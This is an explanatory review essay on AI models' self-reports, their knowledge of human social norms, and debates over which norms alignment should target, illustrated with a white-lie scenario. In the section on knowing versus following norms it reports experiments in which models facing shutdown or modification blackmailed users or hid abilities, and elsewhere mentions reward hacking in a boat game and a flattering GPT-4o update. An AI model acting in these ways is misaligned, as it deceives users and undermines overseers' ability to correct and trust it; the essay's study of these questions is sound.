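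Post-training can also lead models to claim more of an inner life. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) compared 67 base models with their post-trained versions and found that 62 of the post-trained versions claimed more of a "permitted" inner life, such as warmth and a sense of meaning. The same training suppressed claims to experiences that developers might consider unsafe, although the models still readily attributed such experiences to others.

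Post-training as a whole may affect theory of mind scores, even if switching off safety behaviour does not. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) found that the base version of Qwen2.5-7B answered 9% of second-order false-belief questions correctly, while the instruction-tuned version answered 94% correctly. But *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open models on simpler, first-order stories and found that size predicted accuracy but instruction tuning did not. The benefit of instruction tuning may depend on how hard the questions are and on whether a base model can show its ability by completing a sentence.

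Most of these models are small, and all are far weaker than the best current ones. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) measured denials of consciousness in 115 commercial models, so training to deny consciousness is not confined to small models. But nobody has shown that the largest models also underrate animals, and the differences between Llama and the Gemma models make it risky to assume that they do.

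### Questionnaires made for people

Like the false-belief task, a questionnaire made for people may measure something else in a model. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) reviews earlier research in which models' personality scores changed significantly when researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the answers. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found that a single underlying dimension accounted for 47% of the differences between models across 45 questionnaire scores. If steering moves a model along such a dimension, its answers about animals, God and hope could all change together, and those changes would not be independent evidence that the model had become more human-like.

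A model cannot truthfully answer some of the survey questions the way a person would. The General Social Survey asks how often respondents attended religious services at the age of 11 or 12, and whether they had a bar or bat mitzvah. A model that answers as people do is closer to the human distribution, but it is describing a childhood it never had. A model whose answers affirm life after death as often as Americans' answers do is better at representing their views, but not more accurate about death or kinder to people.

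The results also don't show that the steered models are conscious, and Kim and colleagues take no position on this. Šekrst argues that because the researchers built the vector from texts that affirm or deny consciousness, it captures a tendency to produce one kind of statement, not the state the statement describes. OLMo 2's statements depended on the wording of the request. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 responses to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day, with walks by the river and birdsong, in 24 of 25 responses. Šekrst's argument applies to denials too, since a model trained to say that it isn't conscious would say so whether or not it was.

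## How well models know human norms

Descriptive norms are what people in a group do or judge acceptable. For example, people judge shouting more acceptable at a football game than in church. To test how well models have learned these norms from their training text, researchers ask people to rate everyday behaviour and ask models to estimate the ratings. In the General Social Survey comparison, the models gave their own answers instead of estimating people's.

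### Everyday norms in the United States

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) uses 555 scenarios that combine 37 behaviours with 15 situations, such as flirting at a job interview or singing on a bus. In 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario received about 40 ratings. Four models then estimated the average rating of every scenario.

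They scored each participant and model by mean absolute error, the average distance from the group's ratings:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − mᵢ|

Here xᵢ is the participant's rating or the model's estimate for scenario i, mᵢ is the group average and n is the number of scenarios. Someone who rates two scenarios 8 and 3 when the averages are 6 and 4 is off by 2 and 1, so their error is 1.5.

GPT-4.5's error was 0.68, lower than that of any of the 555 participants. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each had a lower error than at least 98% of them. The researchers also calculated R², the share of the variation in average ratings that a model's estimates account for. GPT-5 had a higher R² than GPT-4.5 (0.91 versus 0.89) despite its larger error (0.81). This is possible because a constant bias does not affect R². A model that rated everything one point too high would have a perfect R² of 1 and an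 error of 1.

The participants gave their own opinions, while the models predicted the average opinion. GPT-4.5's scores therefore do not mean that it has better manners, or even a better sense of manners, than every American in the study. Suppose half of people rate kissing at the movies 2 and the other half rate it 7. The average is 4.5, so every person is off by 2.5, while a model that answers 4.5 gets a perfect score even though nobody gave that rating.

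Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard, not a personal taste. A 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, made the comparison fairer by asking 320 people to estimate the average rating too. Six models still clearly beat the average person, partly because people often gave extreme answers even when asked for an average. The earlier difference in tasks therefore doesn't explain all of the models' advantage.

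Pooling people's estimates cancelled out much of the error because people made different mistakes, but pooling the models' estimates helped little because the models tended to make the same ones. In the 2025 study, for example, three of the four models rated reading in church well below the human average of 6.4, perhaps because people had a hymn book in mind while the models' ratings reflected reading a novel. All four also underrated mumbling at the movies, which may be more polite than talking there at normal volume. Someone who checks one model's advice against another's may therefore get the same error twice. The most accurate estimates in the follow-up came from combining those of people and models.

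### Ninety societies

A model could do well on American norms without knowing how norms differ elsewhere. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested this by having four models estimate the average rating that each of 90 societies gave to each of 150 scenarios. The actual ratings, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, came from a survey of 25,422 people published in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025).

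The researchers measured separately whether the models got the size and the pattern of the differences between societies right. For size, they divided the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. A ratio of 1 means the model's estimates vary as much across societies as the survey averages do. For pattern, they correlated the estimates with the survey averages, which shows whether the model correctly identifies which societies are more accepting. An example with three imaginary societies shows how a model can get one right and the other wrong.

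| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Size ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1 | 0 | 1 | | |
| First model | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Second model | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first model puts the societies in the right order but understates the differences between them. The second gets the size of the differences right but confuses A with B. These averages over the 150 scenarios show that the real models made both errors.

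| Model | Size ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Some of the measured variation between societies is sampling error. Correcting for this raises the size ratios to between 0.47 and 0.54, and a similar correction raises the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40.

These results are compatible with the American ones. Within a single society, the models' estimates correlated with the survey across scenarios at 0.83 to 0.87 on average. A model can achieve this by rating as worse the acts that people almost everywhere find worse. The models understated the differences between societies, but they were not simply avoiding extreme numbers, since they spread their ratings within each society more widely than people did.

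The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's average correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The survey asked what someone who disapproved of each act would see as its main problem, and the models did best on acts that people called vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this is because people write more about cultural differences of this kind. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only 15 behaviours.

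The models' errors were also smaller for more developed societies. The correlation between error and the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, education and life expectancy, ranged from −0.52 to −0.77. However, more developed societies had more typical norms and drew sharper distinctions between scenarios, and the models did better on societies with either property. Controlling for both properties removed most, and sometimes all, of the link between error and development.

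Prompting in the local language helped a little. In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, it raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in variation. But some of the added variation may come from the language itself rather than from knowledge of the society. Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide a check because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model recovered the differences between the two countries, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

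When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave estimates closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. But actual American ratings ranked only 4th to 24th closest among the 90 societies, so the models' default reflected their own estimates of American norms more than the actual norms.

The models also had trouble judging how norms had changed over time. The researchers asked them what people would have answered twenty years earlier and compared their answers with an older survey of 26 of the societies. Gemini got the direction of change right for 65% of scenarios, and the other models for 46% to 52%. Always guessing that people had become more permissive would have been right for 56%.

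The survey is an imperfect standard, because about 70% of its participants were students and the average participant was 28. The skewed sample probably doesn't explain the weak correlations, because when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students and compared its answers with the students' ratings, the correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

### How strictly people apply a norm

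A model that knows a norm must still judge how much it matters when someone would rather not follow it. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) presents scenarios in which a local norm conflicts with a personal preference, and the model has to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference. In an example on the project page, a guest in a Japanese home would prefer to keep their shoes on.

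The researchers gave 63 such scenarios to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked what each person would do and what would be socially appropriate, then asked six models, five of them small, the same questions. Qwen, Llama and GPT-5.4-mini chose the norm more often than people did, while OLMo chose the preference more often. DeepSeek and Mistral came closest to the human rate.

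The wording of the task also matters. In the main benchmark, which did not use the survey questions, Mistral allowed the preference in fewer than 1% of cases, and hardly more often even when both host and guest wanted to ignore the norm. Post-training had no consistent effect, making Llama and Qwen more likely to allow preferences and DeepSeek and Mistral less likely.

None of the models reliably identified which scenarios divide people. The best correlation between human disagreement and variation in a model's answers was 0.24. If 60% of people would take off their shoes, a model that always recommends doing so matches the majority, but its answers don't reflect the other 40%. People disagreed most about scenarios set in their own country, so they may disagree about a norm that looks settled to outsiders.

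In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that models are too strict. They asked 871 people what others would and should do after someone breaks a norm, for instance by taking credit for a coworker's work. People expected family and close friends to do nothing 22% of the time, acquaintances 38% and strangers 60%. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted too much punishment and too little inaction, and their predictions matched people's less closely as the relationship became more distant. The models were especially likely to predict gossip and verbal confrontation. When asked what observers *should* do, they chose gossip less and confrontation more, while people still preferred restraint.

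A user who relies on such a model could become needlessly afraid of what the neighbours will do, or too ready to confront them. But Rai and colleagues recorded only what people expect bystanders to do. If people underestimate how much others gossip, the models could be wrong about those expectations but right about actual behaviour.

### Advice on real dilemmas

People who ask a chatbot for advice seldom give it a rating scale or two options to choose from. Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, therefore used 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio programme on which a panel, usually of three guests, advises listeners. In one, a woman learns only by asking that her partner still goes for walks with his ex-girlfriend. Each model received the dilemma without the panel's advice and answered in its own words. Other models then listed the actions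 that the guests and the tested model had recommended or discouraged, and matched the two lists.

The researchers calculated two scores and averaged them:

Stated agreement = A / (N₁ + N₂)

Explicit agreement = A / (A + C)

A is the number of matched actions on which both sides take the same view, and C is the number on which they take opposite views. N₁ and N₂ are the lengths of the two lists. For example, if the guests recommend telling Finn how she feels and advise against asking him to stop seeing Pia, while a model recommends both actions, stated agreement is 1/4, explicit agreement is 1/2 and the average is 0.375.

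Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, scored highest at 0.568. GPT-5 scored 0.521, and Odin-large, from a Danish company, scored lowest at 0.484. These scores are better than they look, because the formula gives two identical lists only 0.5 for stated agreement. If each action has just one match, the highest possible average is therefore 0.75.

Mistral Small may lead more because its advice is brief than because it knows Danish norms. Each suggestion a model makes that the guests did not make lowers its stated agreement, and Kostiuk and colleagues found that Mistral Small gave shorter and vaguer advice than the larger Mistral model. The guests are also public figures on an entertainment show and may avoid unpopular opinions. Scoring ordinary Danes on the same dilemmas would show whether 0.568 is high or low.

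### Supplying norms at run time

If a model overlooks a relevant norm, another model can supply it. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a version of Qwen3.5-9B to read a request and list the norms that apply. A second model, left unchanged, then receives those norms and answers the request. In one example, the added norms led the second model to include suitable clothing in its advice about sunscreen.

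To make the training examples, the researchers took 610 norms covering 124 countries and regions from the *Whose Norms?* scenarios. For many of these norms, they wrote one scene in which someone was about to act, one in which someone followed the norm and one in which someone broke it. The first model had to name the same norm each time, so it could not assume that whatever people did was normal.

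The table shows results for the small model Qwen3.5-4B on SafeWorld, a benchmark of questions that involve culture. The first score column gives the share of answers that mention at least one norm from the benchmark's reference list. The second gives the share of each answer's claims about norms that match the list, averaged across answers.

| Source of the norms | Answers with a matching norm | Claims that match |
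|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| Untrained model | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| Untrained model shown three examples | 74.1% | 49.3% |
| NORMCRAFT | 76.8% | 53.2% |

Most of the gain came from having any model write down the norms first, and the training may add little. Two people checked the answers to 50 of the questions and found a matching norm in 73% with NORMCRAFT, 75% with the untrained model shown three examples, and 51% without any guidance. The difference between 73% and 75% could easily be chance. Reminders helped similarly on SimpleToM.

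The method also passes on the first model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method can make a country seem culturally uniform or present a common practice as an obligation. A statement such as "guests remove their shoes" does not indicate how many people care or how much, which models already have trouble estimating.

### Knowing a norm and following it

A model that predicts people's judgements perfectly may still behave badly. In *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström welcomes the American study but criticises a blog post by three of its researchers for confusing knowledge of norms with an inclination to follow them.

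People show the same gap, which can go in either direction. In the survey by Borah and colleagues, Brazilians chose the personal preference 42% of the time for themselves but only 30% when asked what was appropriate. Americans chose it 23% of the time for themselves and 27% when asked what was appropriate, so they were slightly stricter with themselves than they thought society required.

Häggström cites experiments in which models facing modification or shutdown blackmailed a user or hid their abilities. He has little doubt that these models knew they were breaking social norms. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares ethics tests for models to the civil service examinations of imperial China. Those exams required convincing essays on Confucian ethics, so they selected people who could work out what the examiners wanted to hear, whether or not they lived by those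 ethics.

The same objection applies to the norm surveys. Researchers could test both a model's knowledge of norms and its conduct by asking it to rate how acceptable an act is, then giving it a task in which that act would help it succeed. If it rated the act as unacceptable and did it anyway, teaching it more about norms would be unlikely to change its conduct.

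## Which norms a model should be shaped to match

Before training a model to follow human norms, developers have to decide which norms to use. Surveys can establish descriptive norms, which are what most people do or think, but not prescriptive norms, which are what people ought to do regardless. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that AI cannot become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because people can be mistaken. Developers would still have to decide whose choices to include, and whether to exclude people who behave terribly.

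### Helen's encyclopedias

In one of the Strange Stories, Helen wants a rabbit, but her parents give her encyclopedias. To spare their feelings, she tells them, "It's lovely, thank you. It's just what I wanted." Suppose her father repeats this to a chatbot, adds that she hasn't opened the encyclopedias and keeps drawing rabbits, and asks whether the books were a good choice. A model with good theory of mind will infer that Helen was disappointed and hid it, and that her father hopes to hear "yes". It will infer this whichever norms it follows, but the right reply depends on those norms.

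Models have had trouble with the inferences themselves. *TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 conversations built around white lies. Each has a lie, the truth it conceals and a reason for lying, and only some of the characters know all three. People answered over 85% of every type of question correctly. No model reached 50% when it had to recognise both that a statement was false and that the speaker meant to protect someone. A DeepSeek model picked the right motive from a list 75% of the time, but gave it in its own words only 26% to 36% of the time, depending on the scoring method.

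The human figure comes from only 12 people, and the models tested, including GPT-4o and o1, are old. Current models may do much better, but even a model that understands white lies perfectly needs a policy on whether to tell them. Liu and colleagues do not advocate models that tell white lies, and they question whether models should copy human social behaviour to this extent.

### The most common answer and the full range

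The simplest target is the answer most people would give. Developers can measure it, and models already predict average judgements of everyday behaviour well. If most people would tell Helen's father that the encyclopedias were a lovely idea, a model shaped to match them would say so too. He would feel better, but he might buy her another present she doesn't want next year.

A single common answer also hides disagreement. Researchers in pluralistic alignment want models to represent diverse human values and perspectives. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) defines three ways to do this: distributional, Overton and steerable pluralism.

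Under distributional pluralism, the model's answers vary in the same proportions as those of a chosen population:

P_model(y | x) = P_population(y | x)

Here x is the question and y is a possible answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of people would praise the present, 25% would gently mention the rabbit and 15% would say it was a bad choice. The model would give each reply that often. If Helen's father asked in two separate chats, the chance of getting two different replies would be

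1 − (0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15²) = 0.555

Giving each answer as often as the public does is a good property in a model that stands in for survey respondents. Researchers often test for it with opinion surveys, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes. It is a poor way to advise one person, because that person would get an opinion picked at random from the public's.

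Overton pluralism puts the whole range into every reply. If W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers to question x, the model should produce

M(x) = W(x)

The model could explain each view in one response. Helen's father would learn that some people value a present that will educate a child, while others think it should be something the child wants, and he could make up his own mind. This respects disagreement better than a random draw, but someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. It may also be more than he asked for, and he could take a careful survey of opinion about his present as a "no".

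Developers can directly train a model to present several perspectives. An earlier system combined a main model with several models of particular communities and needed another model to summarise their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to give the range of views itself. Ordinary training on people's preferences may also encourage such answers, but only as far as users like them.

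### The norms of the user's community

Steerable pluralism means a developer or user can reliably make the model reflect a particular perspective, such as a culture's. A model steered to the norms of the father's community would praise the encyclopedias if people there never criticise a parent's present, or mention the rabbit if they value frankness between friends.

Gabriel points out that a community's shared moral beliefs help people cooperate and keep their relationships stable, and that aligning AI with those beliefs would rule out many malicious uses. However, a community can widely support practices that oppress some of its members. If a model followed local norms everywhere, whoever is in the majority or in power would control how it treats everyone else.

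It also risks treating people only as members of their culture. Borah and colleagues found that models let personal preferences override local norms more readily in Western and Latin American settings than in East Asian, South Asian and Middle Eastern ones. Some cultures do enforce norms more strictly, but a user in Delhi who wants to break with custom may need a model to take that wish as seriously as it would for a user in Denver.

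Some communities discourage people from talking about what others think. Anthropologists use the term "opacity of other minds" for the belief, found in some Pacific societies, including the Urapmin of Papua New Guinea, that nobody can know what is in another person's heart. Where people also consider it improper to guess aloud, "Helen was disappointed but didn't want to hurt you" would be a bad reply even if it were true. The model could mention the drawings and let her father decide what they say about her feelings.

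This norm concerns what people say, so a model that follows it could still use its inferences to choose a tactful reply. But most theory of mind tests require the model to state what a character thinks. A model trained not to state such inferences could fail these tests because of its politeness, much as GPT-4 lost marks on the faux pas test because of its caution. Liu and colleagues add that people communicate less directly in some languages and cultures, and that their English-only benchmark may not apply there.

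### Human errors and changing norms

The most common answer, the full range of answers and the community's answer are all descriptive targets, so a model that matches them will also copy people's mistakes. People who know that Helen wanted a rabbit may overestimate how obvious this was to her father, just as people who knew the violin's location misjudged where Vicki would look. A model that copied this error would blame Helen's father too much.

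It is not always clear what counts as an error. Philosophers disagree about whether the Knobe effect, in which people more readily call a side effect intentional if it is harmful, is a mistake or part of what "intentional" means. On average, people rate animals' minds more highly than safety-trained models do, but the gap does not show which ratings are more accurate. Kim and colleagues mention a growing interest in AI that serves other sentient creatures as well as humans, but a survey of how much people care about animals cannot establish whether they care enough.

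Norms also change, and models are poor at judging the direction of change. A model matched to the norms of 1950 might have told Helen's father that a child should be grateful for whatever she gets. Developers could update their models regularly, but a widely used model could slow change by repeating outdated norms to millions of people. Some changes are for the worse, so even an up-to-date model would not always follow the better norm.

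### What the user wants

Perhaps the model should set aside other people's views and give Helen's father what he wants. Gabriel shows that this could mean several things. The table applies Gabriel's six possible goals for AI to the father's question.

| What the model follows | What this means | Possible reply to Helen's father |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What he tells it to do | A verdict on the present, and nothing else |
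| Expressed intentions | What he means by the request | Reassurance or ideas for next year, depending on why he asked |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour shows he prefers | Praise, if he usually responds well to praise |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | The truth, if he would want to know that Helen was disappointed |
| Interests | What is objectively best for him | Whatever will help him get on with Helen, welcome or not |
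| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Depends on how much honesty, kindness and Helen's privacy matter |

Following instructions literally is risky because people leave much unsaid. Gabriel cites an AI system that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by going in circles without finishing the race. Better theory of mind should help a model understand what people intend, which avoids many such failures, but people can also intend something foolish or cruel.

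A model can observe revealed preferences, but many different goals fit the same behaviour. If Helen's father thanks the model for its praise, he may have wanted comfort, or he may have wanted the truth and believed that he got it. People also prefer things that harm them, as in addiction, and some want to harm others. Those who have had few opportunities may have learned to want little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. A person may click on a link without benefiting from it or thinking it worthwhile.

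### What people would endorse on reflection

A natural response is to shape the model to follow the preferences people would have if they were informed and thought clearly. Helen's father might enjoy praise now but prefer, on reflection, to have learned what his daughter likes. A model shaped this way would avoid flattery and put the user's considered judgement above a passing mood.

However, the model can't observe these preferences, so it has to predict them. It could override what he actually wants in favor of what it wrongly predicts he would want. Reflection does not guarantee good aims either. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that a perfectly rational and informed person can still want to harm themselves or others. Some philosophers reply that reason also rules out worthless aims, such as spending one's life counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which aims it supports.

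Aiming at the user's objective interests would avoid some of this, since people broadly agree that health, security and good relationships matter. But it is sometimes wrong to serve a person's interests, since stealing, for example, might benefit the user. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* also asks whether developers should consider only the user or other people as well. Helen is not part of the conversation, but a blunt reply would reveal the disappointment she hid for her father's sake, while a reply that protects her secret may leave her without the rabbit.

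### The standards of a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) propose aligning a model with the standards of its role instead of with people's preferences. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, which is narrower than human morality and may differ from what its user prefers. People's ratings are useful as evidence of what the role requires. When a rater marks down a cruel reply to Helen's father, her rating helps the model learn a standard of harmlessness rather than her own taste in replies.

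This would explain why the right reply could differ between products. A gift adviser should say that the encyclopedias were a poor choice and suggest something else. A family counsellor might ask how Helen looked when she unwrapped them. A chatbot that the father has asked to play a doting grandmother could praise them without misleading him, since he knows it is playing a part.

The weakness of the proposal is that the role of AI assistant is so new. Doctors and lawyers have had centuries to work out what their professions require, while AI assistants have existed in their present form for only a few years. For now, the companies that sell them largely decide what the role requires.

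### Rules written by developers

Written rules have the advantage that outsiders can read them, criticise them and test whether models follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

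The new Spec combines several of the targets discussed above. Intentions are the foundation, but OpenAI sets firm boundaries, and developers who build on its models can add further boundaries within those limits. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social and professional norms, so the standards of communities and roles are also among the targets.

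Reflection plays a more limited role. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention the possible regret and help the user think it over, but it should not act on a guess about the user's later choice as if the user had already made it.

The model would therefore probably give Helen's father a kind but truthful reply. It could call the encyclopedias thoughtful, say the drawings suggest Helen would have liked a rabbit, admit that it can't be sure, and encourage him to ask her. It should not order the rabbit, even if it has access to his bank account.

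Mowshowitz calls the five values good but notes that they often conflict. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what to do in hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI played down kindness, curiosity and love of humanity as part of retiring guidance on style, and whether a model should be kind to Helen's father is not really a question of style.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue, which Mowshowitz contrasts with OpenAI's focus on rules of action. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic considers a case very close to Helen's. It accepts that many people think it is fine to say they love a present they dislike, but it does not want Claude to tell even white lies of this kind. Claude may still choose what to emphasise and speak compassionately. Anthropic has thus deliberately chosen a prescriptive norm stricter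 than the descriptive one, so a Claude model that met it would match ordinary human behaviour less closely.

The main objection to developers' rules is that a company with its own interests chooses them for everyone who uses its models. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* partly answers this objection. The company wants models to follow instructions from users and developers within the Spec, instead of deciding for themselves what benefits humanity. Otherwise, it argues, OpenAI would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. This reduces the company's influence, but OpenAI still decides which instructions a model should refuse.

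Models may also fail to follow the rules. *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between what developers promise and how their models behave. One example it gives is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew because it made the model too flattering.

### Who should decide

Gabriel argues that the main task is to find a fair way of choosing principles, not to discover the true morality and build it into machines. Even someone who had discovered it could not convince everyone else by evidence and argument, so they would have to impose it. Gabriel considers three ways of choosing principles that people with different values could accept.

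One approach is to look for principles that people already share, even if their reasons differ. Human rights are the best candidate, because several religious and philosophical traditions support them. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid serious harms and offer no guidance on encyclopedias. Broader principles can be vague. An early version of Anthropic's constitution, which Street quotes, included an instruction to prefer responses that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". People can agree with this and still disagree about what to tell Helen's father.

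Existing codes of AI ethics have a similar problem. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents that found growing agreement on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what the principles mean. Companies wrote the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation.

Another method is the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". People choose principles without knowing their moral beliefs or their position in society, so they can't favour themselves. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and probably under human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. In Helen's case, someone who didn't know whether they would be the father or the daughter might reject both flattery, which leaves him ignorant, and a blunt reply, which exposes her. People behind the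 veil could still disagree about how much to tell him.

The third method is to combine people's views, for example by voting. This can fail even when everyone has a clear opinion. Suppose three groups of equal size each rank three possible replies to Helen's father.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Praise the present | Gently mention the rabbit | Ask what he thinks |
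| B | Gently mention the rabbit | Ask what he thinks | Praise the present |
| C | Ask what he thinks | Praise the present | Gently mention the rabbit |

Groups A and C prefer praise to mentioning the rabbit, A and B prefer mentioning the rabbit to asking what he thinks, and B and C prefer asking to praise. Whichever reply the model gives, two thirds of people would prefer the same alternative. The economist Kenneth Arrow and others have proved that every method of combining rankings breaks some condition that seems reasonable.

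Gabriel also describes a democratic approach, in which people discuss and vote on a model's general principles instead of its individual replies. A vote on principles can produce the same kind of cycle, but people can change their rankings during the discussion beforehand. Someone in group A might stop favouring praise after hearing from adults who were too polite as children to ask again for a rabbit.
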